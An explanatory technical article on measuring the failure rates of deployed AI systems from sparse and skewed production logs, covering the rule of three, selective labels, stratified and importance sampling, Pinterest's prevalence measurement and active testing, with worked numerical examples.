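# Monitoring deployed AI systems for failures when production logs are sparse and skewed

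## Why do production logs show so few of an AI system's failures?

Monitoring a deployed AI system means checking, after release, whether it still does what its operator requires. The system may be a chatbot, an agent (a language model that carries out tasks by operating other software), a classifier that removes forbidden posts from a social network, or a model that warns nurses about a patient. Before release, the operator chooses the inputs used to test the system. After release, the public chooses the inputs, and the operator learns what happened mainly from the production log, the stored record of what the live system received, produced and did.

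Production logs contain almost nothing about whether an AI system's answers, actions or decisions were good, because a wrong answer is recorded in the same form as a right one. A chatbot's log typically holds each message and reply with the time, the model version and an account number. An agent's log also includes the commands it issued and the results that came back. A lending model's log holds the application, the score and the decision.

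Somebody has to decide what counts as a failure. From here on, a failure is an output or action that breaks a stated requirement, whether or not it harms anyone and whether or not anyone notices. An assistant that gives a customer the wrong refund deadline has failed even if the customer never wanted the money back. An incident is a failure, or group of failures, that caused or nearly caused harm and that somebody recorded as such, for instance in a public incident database. A label is the judgement that a logged case is or is not a failure. It can come from a person who reads the case, from a later outcome such as an unpaid loan, or from an AI grader, a language model instructed to label outputs using a written definition of failure. Human readers are slow and expensive, so every operator has a label budget, the number of cases it can label in a given period.

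Ordinary software monitoring doesn't help much here. It tracks uptime, the share of time that a service responds, and error codes, the numbers that a server returns when a request breaks. A server that returns a confident falsehood does well on both. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide to medical AI for clinicians, gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals had deployed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it at one large academic centre, it had missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations. The software was running and producing scores the whole time, so a dashboard of uptime and error codes would not be expected to show either problem.

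### Four measures and a running example

Suppose an assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, 100 of which contain a particular failure, and its operator has enough staff to label 2,000 conversations a day. The operator also has a monitor, meaning any procedure that reads a live system's inputs, outputs or actions and signals possible failures, such as a list of suspicious phrases or a second model. This monitor is a good one, catching 90 of the 100 failures and wrongly flagging only 1% of the conversations without the failure.

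| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all cases in live use that are failures of a given kind | 100 of 1,000,000, or 0.01% |
| Recall | Share of real failures that the monitor flags | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of sound cases that the monitor wrongly flags | 9,999 of 999,900, or 1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are real failures | 90 of 10,089, or 0.9% |

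In the last row, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate is wrong in more than 99% of its flags, because only one conversation in 10,000 is a failure. In 10,000 conversations, it would raise about 100 false alarms and have only one failure to catch. If a tenth of all conversations were failures, the same monitor would have a precision of 91%. For half of its flags to be real at the lower failure rate, it could wrongly flag no more than about one sound conversation in 11,000.

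An operator can measure the precision in the table fairly easily by labelling a sample of the conversations the monitor flagged. Recall is harder to measure because it also depends on how many failures the monitor missed, and those are among the roughly 990,000 conversations that nobody had a reason to open.

### Sparse logs

Production logs can be sparse, meaning they hold few failures and few labels, and they can be skewed, meaning the cases in them, or the cases with labels, differ systematically from live use as a whole. Labelling more cases fixes sparseness, though it takes effort. If the log is skewed, more labels make the estimated failure rate more precise but leave it biased.

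Sparseness alone makes failures hard to find. If the staff in the running example read 2,000 randomly chosen conversations a day, they should expect to see 0.2 failures a day. The chance of seeing at least one on a given day is 1 − 0.9999^2000, or about 18%, so on about four days out of five they find none. Labelling a single day's log in full would take them 500 days.

Staff produce 60,000 labels a month and find six failures on average. Even if the system doesn't change, the monthly count will vary by chance, falling between 2 and 11 in about 96% of months. If the failure rate doubles, the average rises to 12, but the count will still be 11 or lower in nearly half of months. An operator who relies on plain random sampling could therefore miss a doubling for quite a while. This is one reason operators use weighted sampling, in which staff draw suspicious cases more often and correct for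 the uneven sampling afterwards.

An operator who finds no failures in a sample can still estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes a simple method, the rule of three, for surgeons who have performed an operation many times without a particular complication. If an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is greater than 30.

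If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n random cases are all sound is (1 − p)^n. The largest p compatible with a clean sample at the 95% level is the value for which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

In the running example, one day of 2,000 labels without a failure gives an upper bound of 0.15% under the rule, so as many as 1,500 failures a day could be occurring. Fifteen failure-free days in a row, or 30,000 labels, lower the bound to 100 failures a day, the actual number in the example. To claim fewer than ten a day, the staff would need 300,000 labels without a failure, which would take 150 days.

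Even that bound assumes a random sample. The derivation multiplies by 1 − p once for each case, which is valid only if each case was as likely to be a failure as one drawn at random from everything the system did. If staff are one-tenth as likely to read a failing conversation as a sound one, 30,000 clean labels support a bound of about 1,000 failures a day, rather than the 100 the rule gives. An operator who does not know how much less likely staff are to read failing conversations has no bound at all. The bound also doubles if staff overlook half of the failures in the conversations they read.

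Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for longer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that reviewers who see a claim of "no serious adverse effects" should check how thoroughly adverse effects were monitored, how many patients were followed, and for how long. *Missing data as data* gives the example that if 99% of a population report no burglaries, burglary is probably rare, but the same report from only 10% is much weaker evidence. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official drug safety guidance advises against estimating how common a side effect is from the reports that doctors and patients happen to send in. For a side effect found only after a drug went on sale, it recommends that companies apply the rule of three to the patients they studied, even though the result sometimes overstates the frequency. An AI operator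 who divides user complaints by total traffic to get a failure rate is making the calculation that the guidance warns against.

### Skewed logs

Several separate mechanisms skew a log, and one system can suffer from most of them at once.

The simplest reason is that users rarely enter the unusual inputs that expose failures. In 2024 Google opened AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, to everyone in the United States. Within days people were sharing absurd ones, including an answer to how many rocks a person should eat. According to *AI Overviews*, Google's account of the episode, the company had already had testers try to provoke errors, evaluated the system on samples of typical queries, and tried it on a proportion of live search traffic. None of these tests was likely to include the rocks question, because "practically no one" had asked it before the screenshots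 spread. Few web pages treat the question seriously, and the system summarised a satirical article that was on a geological software company's site. The system had this weakness all along, but its traffic contained almost nothing that would expose it. After the publicity, people began sending nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors.

According to the same post, overviews violated content policy on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. That figure may well be accurate, but it counts only harmful or obscene content, so it can miss summaries that are wrong or silly. It also covers only the queries people had sent by then.

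Filters also limit what logs can show. After the episode, Google restricted which queries trigger an overview. This prevents wrong overviews for the restricted queries, but it also leaves no overviews to label. More information is lost if an operator filters conversations before logging them, because the log then omits the filter's own mistakes. If the assistant in the running example turned away another 5,000 conversations a day because they mentioned medicines, and 500 of them contained harmless questions it should have answered, the log would miss those 500 failures. That is five times the number of failures its staff are looking for. If the operator later loosened the filter, harder conversations would enter the log, and an unchanged model would appear to have become worse.

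Lending records keep the full input for every applicant but lack the outcome for those who were refused. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a microlending company on how a model would compare with its human loan officers. When an officer had made a loan that the model would have refused, the data showed whether the borrower repaid. For applicants the officer had refused but the model would have accepted, there was no repayment to examine. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In an analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which D'Amour explains, the range of possible values for the gap in error between model and officers widens in direct proportion to the share of such applicants. Collecting more loans under the same officers does not shrink that share, but comparing officers who work to different standards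 can narrow the range somewhat.

Measuring how far the logged cases differ from the rest usually takes an expensive experiment. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from one such experiment at Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, including many that it would normally have refused. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning that the borrower fell behind for at least three consecutive months, compared with 39% of 39,579 loans accepted in the ordinary way. The paper puts Monedo's historical acceptance rate at 20–40%. If both samples describe the same stream of applicants, these figures imply that between 73% and 84% of loans to refused applicants would have gone bad, which Monedo could not have learned from its log of ordinary loans.

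The gap affects estimates of a model's performance as well as counts of bad loans. Kozodoi and colleagues used accepted applicants to predict how well a scoring model would do on the random sample. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad applicant as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Ignoring the refused applicants gave an error of 0.123, which is large on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Reweighting, a common correction that gives more influence to accepted applicants who resemble the whole applicant population, did no better, with an error of 0.128. It cannot supply information about kinds of applicant the lender never accepts, and it fails outright if officers refused people for unrecorded reasons.

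The paper's own method had an error of 0.011. It keeps the refused applicants in the test, randomly assigns each a label based on a prior estimate of their risk, and repeats the draw many times. In simulations, even badly corrupted estimates gave better results than ignoring the refusals. But the method's inventors ran the test, and with only one lender, so other operators should probably expect worse results. The random loans are the more convincing part of the study, and they were costly because about 1,300 of them went bad.

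Selective labels also occur outside banking. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss trial only if a judge releases that defendant. It adds that tests on approved borrowers misstate both the accuracy and the fairness of lending models. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) reviews the literature and finds instances in medical testing, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation. A moderation team unintentionally creates the problem whenever its reviewers look only at posts that the classifier flagged. The reviewers learn a lot about the classifier's false alarms, but they learn about the posts it let through only from user reports.

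In hospitals, a model's correct predictions can look like errors because doctors act on them. If a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate and a doctor's treatment prevents it, the record shows an alert followed by no deterioration, which later looks like a false alarm. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without treatment, and the model alerts on 80 of them and on 80 other patients. Its recall, here the share of deteriorating patients it flags, is 80%, and its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 50%. If treatment rescues half of the 80 correctly flagged patients, the record will show 60 deteriorations, 40 of them after an alert. Measured recall falls to 67% and measured precision to 25%, although the model has not changed.

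Ansari, Baur and Admon simulated this at scale in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026). When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, the observed recall was off by about 40% of its true value and the observed precision by about 65%. A hospital that relied on these figures might retrain or abandon a model that was saving patients. Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients gives labels the alerts haven't affected, but this becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the alerts. The preprint proposes estimating how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented and adding them to the recorded ones. In the invented case, adding the 40 rescued patients to the 60 recorded deteriorations gives 100, of which the model missed 20, so its recall is again 80%.

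The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. That requires the hospital to have recorded everything that influences both who gets treated and who recovers, which no data can confirm. The method also covers only models that make a single yes-or-no prediction per patient and affect care through their alerts alone. The results come from simulation, so it is still unclear how well hospitals could apply it.

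Some labels arrive late. Monedo could not label a loan as bad until the borrower had missed payments for three months. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes the same problem with a model that predicts whether a patient will survive 30 days, and suggests tracking how well it predicts 5-day survival as an early warning. This shortens the wait but can miss a decline in performance that affects only deaths after day 5. With a 30-day delay, the system in the running example would fail 3,000 times before the first day's labels were complete.

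Delay also skews the labels that have come in so far, in a direction that depends on which label arrives more slowly. When the outcome is survival to 30 days, a patient who dies on the second day can be labeled that day, but a survivor can't be labeled until the thirtieth, so the early labels exaggerate the death rate. With card fraud, the early labels understate the problem, because a payment counts as sound until the cardholder notices it and disputes it, which may take weeks. The most recent period therefore tends to look the cleanest, and a fraud team that doesn't allow for the delay will see an apparent improvement every month.

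### What operators report

The remaining mechanisms concern who complains and whose conversations an operator may read. Much of the evidence on them comes from people who run or study these systems. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) gathered such testimony for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), appeared in March 2026. Center staff held three online workshops in April and May 2025, the first with 33 federal employees, the second with 26 invited outside experts and the third with 157 members of a NIST consortium. (These figures sum to 216, but the report gives the total as more than 250.) Staff also reviewed 87 papers, with a cutoff of June 2025, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by category of monitoring and kind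 of obstacle. The report is good evidence that practitioners run into these problems, but it does not measure how large the problems are, and its quotations come from notes because nobody recorded the sessions.

One participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up feedback surveys, or that only the unhappy ones answer. Rao and colleagues add from the literature that people may not report problems because reporting is too much trouble or because they do not know they can. Users of an assistant notice a rude or useless reply at once but often cannot tell when a fluent reply is false, so the failures that matter most may generate the fewest complaints. Reports can also be fabricated. Google had to deal with many faked screenshots of its AI overviews, along with the real errors.

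Privacy rules and contracts keep whole groups of users out of the logs available for monitoring. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and promises to business customers may also block sharing, according to work that Rao and colleagues cite. A model's developer may therefore know little about how the model behaves in another firm's product. Employers also lack logs of the work questions that staff ask an AI service through personal accounts.

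Exclusions of this kind distort the estimated failure rate when the excluded group fails at a different rate from the rest. Suppose 300,000 of the 1,000,000 daily conversations in the running example come from business customers whose contracts forbid the operator to read them. Suppose also that the failure occurs mostly when the assistant consults a company database, so that 70 of the 100 daily failures are in that group. A perfect random sample of the other 700,000 conversations would give a rate of 30 in 700,000. Applied to all traffic, that rate implies about 43 failures a day, less than half the true number, and the operator could not detect the error from the readable conversations.

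Participants also described fragmented logs. A modern system may spread one request over several services, each with its own record, and Rao and colleagues cite work arguing that with many agents running at once, communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of all of them at a single moment. A failure can therefore go unseen in any single record. For example, one record shows an agent requesting the deletion of a file, and another shows the file system carrying out a valid request. Only someone who compares both with the user's original instruction can see that the user had asked for a copy.

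Drift is a change over time in the inputs a system receives or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. The flood of nonsense queries to Google was drift in the inputs. Drift in the relation occurs when, for example, a new refund policy makes last month's correct answer wrong. Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and several wanted agreed baselines and thresholds that would trigger a review. A skewed log makes this harder because a new filter, a new contract or a wave of complaints can change the recorded failure rate even when the system hasn't changed.

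Most of these complaints stem from a shortage of ground truth, the reliable labels needed to check everything else. Rao and colleagues quote one paper that describes labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", and workshop participants also reported a lack of good reference data. Language models have a further problem, because no later event settles whether a summary left out something important, the way a missed repayment eventually settles whether a loan was a mistake. Two competent readers working from the same written requirement may also label the same summary differently.

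## How can a rare failure rate be measured with few labels?

Weighted sampling can measure the rate of a rare failure more precisely than simple random sampling with the same number of labels, provided the operator knows exactly how much more likely staff are to read one case than another. Survey statisticians had worked out the calculations by the early 1950s.

The operator first gives every logged case a risk score. The score can be crude, such as a count of phrases that users type when an answer disappoints them, or it can come from a trained classifier. The operator converts each score into an inclusion probability, the known chance of drawing that case for labelling, and then draws cases at random using those probabilities. After staff label the drawn cases, the operator divides each label by its case's inclusion probability, so a failure that had a one-in-ten chance of selection counts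 as ten failures.

Dividing each sampled failure by its inclusion probability, π, removes the bias that selective reading would otherwise cause. A failure adds 1/π to the total with probability π and zero otherwise, so it contributes one on average. The expected total therefore equals the true number of failures, even if the score is poor. A poor score does make the estimates vary more around that number.

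### Where the labels should go

Suppose a risk score in the running example flags 10,000 of the day's 1,000,000 conversations, and these flagged conversations contain 80 of the 100 failures. The other 990,000 contain the remaining 20. Staff can still label 2,000 conversations a day.

Plain random sampling turns up an average of 0.2 failures a day, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Each failure found counts as 500 in the estimate. The estimated daily count therefore has a standard error (its typical distance from the true count due to random sampling) of about 224, which is too large for the estimate to be useful when the true count is 100.

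Now suppose staff label 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged conversations, so the inclusion probabilities are 1 in 10 and 1 in 990. Each failure adds about 1/π − 1 to the variance, where π is its inclusion probability. The 80 flagged failures add 80 × 9 = 720, and the 20 unflagged ones add 20 × 989 = 19,780. The total variance is 20,500, which gives a standard error of about 143. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 20 failures that the score missed.

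An equal split therefore gives too many labels to the flagged group. The best split, called Neyman allocation, gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of the labels within it. For a group with failure rate p, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.089 for the flagged conversations and 0.0045 for the others. Multiplying by group size gives 891 and 4,450, so the flagged group gets about a sixth of the labels and the unflagged group gets the rest. The standard error falls to about 119.

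| Division of the 2,000 labels | Flagged | Unflagged | Failures found per day | Standard error of the daily count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | about 20 | about 1,980 | 0.2 | 224 |
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 143 |
| Neyman | about 330 | about 1,670 | 2.7 | 119 |
| In proportion to risk | 1,600 | 400 | 12.8 | 224 |
| Flagged only | 2,000 | 0 | 16 | No valid estimate, since 20 failures have no chance of selection |

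In the fourth row, the flagged group gets 80% of the labels, matching its share of the failures, but the estimated rate is no more precise than with random sampling. Staff would find 64 times as many failures, but each of the 20 unflagged failures has only a 1 in 2,475 chance of being labelled. For independent draws, *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) gives the general rule that the chance of drawing a case should be proportional to the square root of the expected squared error in the prediction for it. If the prediction is that every conversation is sound, this is the square root of the chance of failure. A flagged conversation in the example is about 400 times as likely to be a failure as an unflagged one, so staff should read it about 20 times as often.

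Which conversations a team should label therefore depends on whether it wants to collect failures or estimate their rate. If it wants examples, perhaps to debug the assistant or train a better monitor, it should read flagged conversations, where it can expect to find 16 failures a day. To estimate the rate, it should use most of its labels on conversations where it will find a failure about once a month. This work is dull, and a manager who judges the programme by failures found per label will be tempted to cut it.

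Neyman allocation depends on the failure rates the operator is trying to measure, but rough guesses are good enough. An operator who believed that the unflagged group held two failures instead of 20 would assign about 1,225 labels to that group and get a standard error of about 131, still better than with an equal split. A guess of zero is harmful, because then nobody reads the unflagged group at all.

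A standard error of 119 is still larger than the count, so the operator has to pool days. Over 30 days, the standard error of the average daily count is about 22 with Neyman allocation and 41 with random sampling. If the failure rate doubled from one month to the next, the expected difference would be about 2.7 standard errors with Neyman allocation and 1.4 with random sampling.

Pooling also deals with a problem in the daily estimates. On about 29 days in 30, staff find no failure in the unflagged group. The estimate is then near 80, and the usual formula, which estimates the variance from the labels in hand, gives a standard error of roughly 49. Both numbers are too low because they are calculated as if the unflagged group had no failures. On about one day in 30, staff find a single failure there, which represents about 590 failures and raises the estimate far above 100. Mislabeling one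 sound conversation in that group has the same effect. The rule of three is a safer guide to the unflagged group. If staff found no failures among its 50,000 labels in a month, the upper limit would be about 60 unflagged failures a day.

*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) explains that YouTube has used the same approach to estimate how many of its videos break its rules. A passage of that post, reproduced in Curated SQL's *Sampling and Estimating Rare Events*, gives a rule of thumb that roughly 100 positive labels are needed for a relative error of no more than 20%. In the running example, where the failure rate is one in 10,000, random sampling would need about 1,000,000 labels to reach that precision, which is 500 days of work. Neyman allocation would reduce this to about 285,000 labels, which would still take 143 days.

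### Weights, effective sample size and the floor

Real risk scores vary continuously, so operators usually give each case its own weight instead of sorting cases into two groups. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest and gives the formulas.

Suppose the operator makes m draws, putting each case back afterwards, and the chance of picking case j on any one draw is p_j. Let y be 1 for a failure and 0 for a sound case, and let x be the size of the case, which is 1 for a conversation or the number of views for a post. The Hansen-Hurwitz ratio estimator of the prevalence is

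θ̂ = Σ (x·y / p) ÷ Σ (x / p),

where both sums run over the m draws. In the equal split above, each flagged conversation has a per-draw chance of 1 in 20,000 and each unflagged one a chance of 1 in 1,980,000. If staff find eight failures, all flagged, the top sum is 8 × 20,000 = 160,000 and the bottom sum is 2 billion. The ratio is 0.00008, or 80 failures per million conversations. Any constant factor in the chances cancels, so relative weights are enough. A ratio of two estimates does have a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows.

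Very uneven weights make an estimate unreliable, because a few cases can dominate both sums. The usual check is Kish's effective sample size, (Σa)² / Σa², where a = x/p is the weight of each draw. It equals the number of draws, m, when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. With 2,000 labels, the effective sample size is about 1,020 for the equal split and about 1,700 for the Neyman split.

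Both splits beat random sampling, although those figures alone could lead a reader to conclude that weighting wasted labels. Kish's formula uses only the weights, so it doesn't account for whether the heavily sampled cases contain more failures. Li and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity, the number of uniformly drawn labels that would give the same accuracy. By that definition, the 2,000 Neyman labels are equivalent to about 7,000 uniformly drawn ones. Operators can use Kish's number to detect extreme weights, but they should read it alongside the count of failures found.

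Every case also needs an inclusion probability above zero. If staff never read unflagged conversations, the estimate in the running example settles at 80, and more labels only make the operator more confident in the wrong number. No correction can fix this, because the unflagged conversations have no labels and an inclusion probability of zero, which can't be used as a divisor. The risk is greatest when a case has no score, for instance because it's new, and the software silently treats the missing score as zero. Pinterest gives unscored content a typical score, such as the day's median, and adds a small constant to every score. Neither step helps with cases that are missing from the log or that staff can't access, because they have no chance of being sampled under any formula.

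### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content violating a given policy, so one widely seen image matters more than many that nobody opens. Dobi and colleagues, who work there, give each item j the weight

w_j = C_j^ν · (s_j^γ + ε),

where C_j is the number of views that day, s_j is a risk score from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its policies, and ε is the small constant that keeps every chance above zero. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the draw. Setting γ to 0 ignores the risk score, and production runs set both exponents to 1.

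The software samples from tens of millions of items while storing only m at a time. For each item, it generates a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes −log(U)/w, where w is the item's weight. It keeps the m items with the smallest results, so items with larger weights are more likely to be sampled. An AI grader then labels the sample, and people check a random part of it. The enforcement scores influence which items are sampled but are never used as labels, so a change in enforcement thresholds doesn't by itself change the estimate.

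Each sampled item is stored with its views broken down by country, part of the site and age of content, so analysts can use the same labelled sample to study different segments. For example, they can check whether a rise is confined to search results without labelling more items, though the interval around the estimate widens as the segment gets smaller. An AI assistant's operator could do the same by storing the product, language and model version with each sampled conversation.

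The system had run daily for over a year when Dobi and colleagues described it. In three policy areas, the share of labelled items that were violations was 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as high when sampling used the risk score as well as views. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the smallest change detectable between two separate weeks was typically 5% to 6.5% of the area's average prevalence, given an 80% chance of detection and a 5% false-alarm rate. Dobi and colleagues call their formula a best case because it assumes that errors on different days are independent. They also found that measured prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is further reason not to use complaints as a failure rate.

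Pinterest reports these production figures only in relative terms because it keeps the absolute prevalence and the quality of its risk models confidential. The violations were surely much more common than one in 10,000, because detecting a 5% change with 10,000 labels a day requires several hundred violations in each day's sample, and the best split in the running example yields fewer than three. Finding more violations also doesn't by itself make the estimate more precise, as the row for risk-proportional sampling showed.

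Dobi and colleagues tested precision by simulating 300,000 items, of which about 0.5% were violations, and drawing 10,000 labels 500 times at each setting. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%, and γ = 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15%. At γ = 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, even though a fifth of the sampled items were violations. Kish's effective sample size had dropped to about 1% of the number of labels, so a few items with very large weights determined each estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend using the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

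A second simulation made the risk score steadily less informative. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the interval widened by 27% under moderate deterioration and 63% under severe deterioration. Kish's effective sample size barely changed, but the deterioration could be detected from the falling count of violations in the sample. In production, staff run the old and new scores side by side whenever they update the risk model. So far, these updates have modestly changed the width of the interval without shifting the estimated rate.

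Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, daily variation comes less from sampling than from unclear policies, inconsistent labels and changes in what people post, so collecting more labels won't remove all of it.

### Combining groups with weights

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026), a preprint from Amazon, combines two sampling methods. Stratified sampling divides the log into groups, or strata, and fixes the number of labels for each, so that chance can't leave one out. Importance sampling draws individual cases by risk score and uses weights to correct for the uneven selection. In stratified importance sampling, the operator gives each group labels in proportion to its size and draws cases by risk score within the group. The operator then divides each result by that case's chance of being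 drawn within its group, and adds up the groups. The operator can choose the whole batch at once, which suits teams that send cases out for labelling overnight.

The combined estimate is unbiased as long as every case that could be an error has some chance of selection. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro claim that it is also more precise than both stratified sampling and importance sampling under mild conditions, but their theorems show that each gain holds if and only if a condition on the variances is met. The combination beats stratified sampling when the score-guided draws reduce the variance within groups on average, even if they increase it in some. It beats importance sampling only if removing the variance between groups reduces the total by more than allocating labels in proportion to group size increases it. An operator can't verify either condition beforehand, since both depend on the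 unknown errors.

The second condition would fail in the running example if the operator used the flag itself to form the two groups. Allocation by size would then assign 20 labels to the flagged group and 1,980 to the rest, and the standard error would return to roughly that of random sampling. Ordinary importance sampling with the square-root rule would keep it near 119. For rare failures, the groups should probably be based on something other than the risk score, such as the product or the model version. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro avoid Neyman allocation because estimating the variance in each group would take many labels, but judging from this example, a rough guess at the variances often seems better than allocation by size.

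They tested the designs on six datasets with known labels, revealing only the labels that each design selected. The table gives some of their results as relative efficiency, which is the squared error of random sampling divided by that of the design. A value of 2 means that the design needs roughly half as many labels as random sampling to reach the same squared error.

| Data and error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
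|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer, 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default, 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Industrial classifier, 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Industrial classifier, 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The breast cancer row is the strongest evidence for the combination, since the risk score alone did slightly worse than random sampling and adding the groups corrected this. Several other gaps are within simulation noise. On the industrial data with 500 labels, for example, the difference between 4.18 and 6.32 is just under two standard errors. On a second set of handwritten digits, with 80 labels, importance sampling alone reached 3.44 and the combination only 2.20. The combination doesn't always win, but it looks like a sound default for an operator who doesn't trust the risk score.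 Even the rarest errors in these tests were 44 times as common as the failure in the running example.

### Active testing

In active testing, each new label can change which case staff read next, whereas the designs so far fix the inclusion probabilities before anyone labels a case. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method under that name. A second model, called the surrogate, predicts the right answer for each unlabelled case, which indicates where the tested model is likely to be wrong. The software draws one case at random, favouring those with a high expected error, and a person labels it. The software can then retrain the surrogate on the new label before the next draw.

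Since the chances now depend on earlier labels, the correction is more elaborate. With N cases in the pool and M labels in total, the m-th label gets the weight

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1)·q) − 1),

where q is the chance with which that case was picked from those remaining. The estimate is the average of the M weighted errors. If the draw is uniform, q is 1/(N − m + 1), the bracket vanishes and every weight is 1. A case that was unlikely to come up gets a larger weight. Without the weights, the estimate would make the model look worse than it is, because the draw favours hard cases.

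Kossen and colleagues draw cases in proportion to expected error. In image classification tests, they needed about a quarter as many labels as uniform sampling on the simpler datasets and about half as many on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. For a yes-or-no failure with exactly known risks, their method has no advantage over random sampling (fourth row of the first table). Their tests on accuracy still showed gains, perhaps because real surrogates' risk estimates vary less between cases than the true risks do.

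Drawing the cases the tested model is least sure about can work worse than uniform sampling. Kossen and colleagues found this with an image classifier trained on only 250 examples. Cases that the model gets wrong with confidence have a tiny chance of being drawn, and a huge weight when they are. The best surrogate in that test was a random forest, a much simpler kind of model, which helped because it made different mistakes from the classifier. The experiments also set a minimum chance of being drawn for every case, which caps the weights.

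Language models make the guide harder to build. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation needed by using a surrogate that takes less compute to run and needs no updating between labels. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tried to extend this approach from classification to free-text answers, but it did no better than uniform sampling. They first suspected the uncertainty measure, which treats two phrasings of the same answer as disagreement, but replacing it with one based on meaning did not help. They attributed the failure to the weights, because the surrogate was often sure about questions on which the tested model was not.

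Their remedy returns to sampling by group. The cheaper model answers each question ten times, and the software sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning. The number of labels each group gets depends on its size and on its variance, which is estimated from the same ten answers. Within a group, every question is equally likely to be labeled, so no single label can get an extreme weight. Across four benchmarks, this method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same precision. On one benchmark, squared error relative to uniform sampling was 91% when labels were split by group size alone, 84% with the new rule, and 83% with a perfect Neyman split.

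That last figure shows there was little to gain on these benchmarks, probably because wrong answers are common in every group. There is more to gain when failures are rare, and the perfect split in the running example removes over 70% of the squared error. But the recipe would have to change to achieve that. It adds a constant of 0.75 to an estimated standard deviation that can't exceed 0.5, so no question can be more than about 1.7 times as likely to be chosen as another, while the running example needs a ratio of 20. Liu and colleagues also tested only questions with checkable answers, which most conversations with an assistant lack.

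### When the guide is wrong

Suppose users of the assistant change how they phrase things, and the flagged group now holds only 20 of the 100 failures. Splitting labels equally between the groups now gives a standard error of about 282, compared with 224 for random sampling. Giving the flagged group 80% of the labels raises the standard error to about 445, while the old Neyman split gives about 219. Labeling the unflagged group therefore also limits the error if the score gets worse at identifying failures.

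Li and colleagues show the same danger in real data. They used a survey taken after an American election to estimate a candidate's approval, and let a deliberately undertrained model choose whom to ask. This gave less precise estimates than uniform sampling. Their remedy mixes the two rules, π = (1 − ρ)·π_active + ρ·π_uniform, and chooses the share ρ that minimises the predicted variance, while allowing for errors in that prediction. The mixture was more precise than either rule alone. It is guaranteed to do no worse than uniform sampling only for large samples, and only if the operator eventually learns where the model errs, which could take a very long time when failures are rare.

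A fixed mixture gives a weaker guarantee but needs no such learning. If the operator draws half its labels uniformly, every case has at least half the chance of selection it would have under uniform sampling. The standard error is then at most about 1.4 times that of uniform sampling, however bad the score is. In the example with the stale score, the figure falls from 445 to about 258.

The model's predictions can also be part of the estimate itself. Li and colleagues' estimator starts with the model's prediction for every case, then adds the weighted difference between label and prediction for the cases that people read. Accurate predictions keep these differences small, and the estimate remains unbiased even when the predictions are poor. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar correction to active testing and selects cases to suit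 it. In tests on tabular data and images, the method was more accurate than existing ones, and its confidence intervals reached the intended reliability with substantially fewer labels. Neither estimator helps much with a failure to which the model assigns a probability near zero, because the case is unlikely to be selected and the difference between its label and prediction is close to 1.

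## How far can an AI model replace human labellers?

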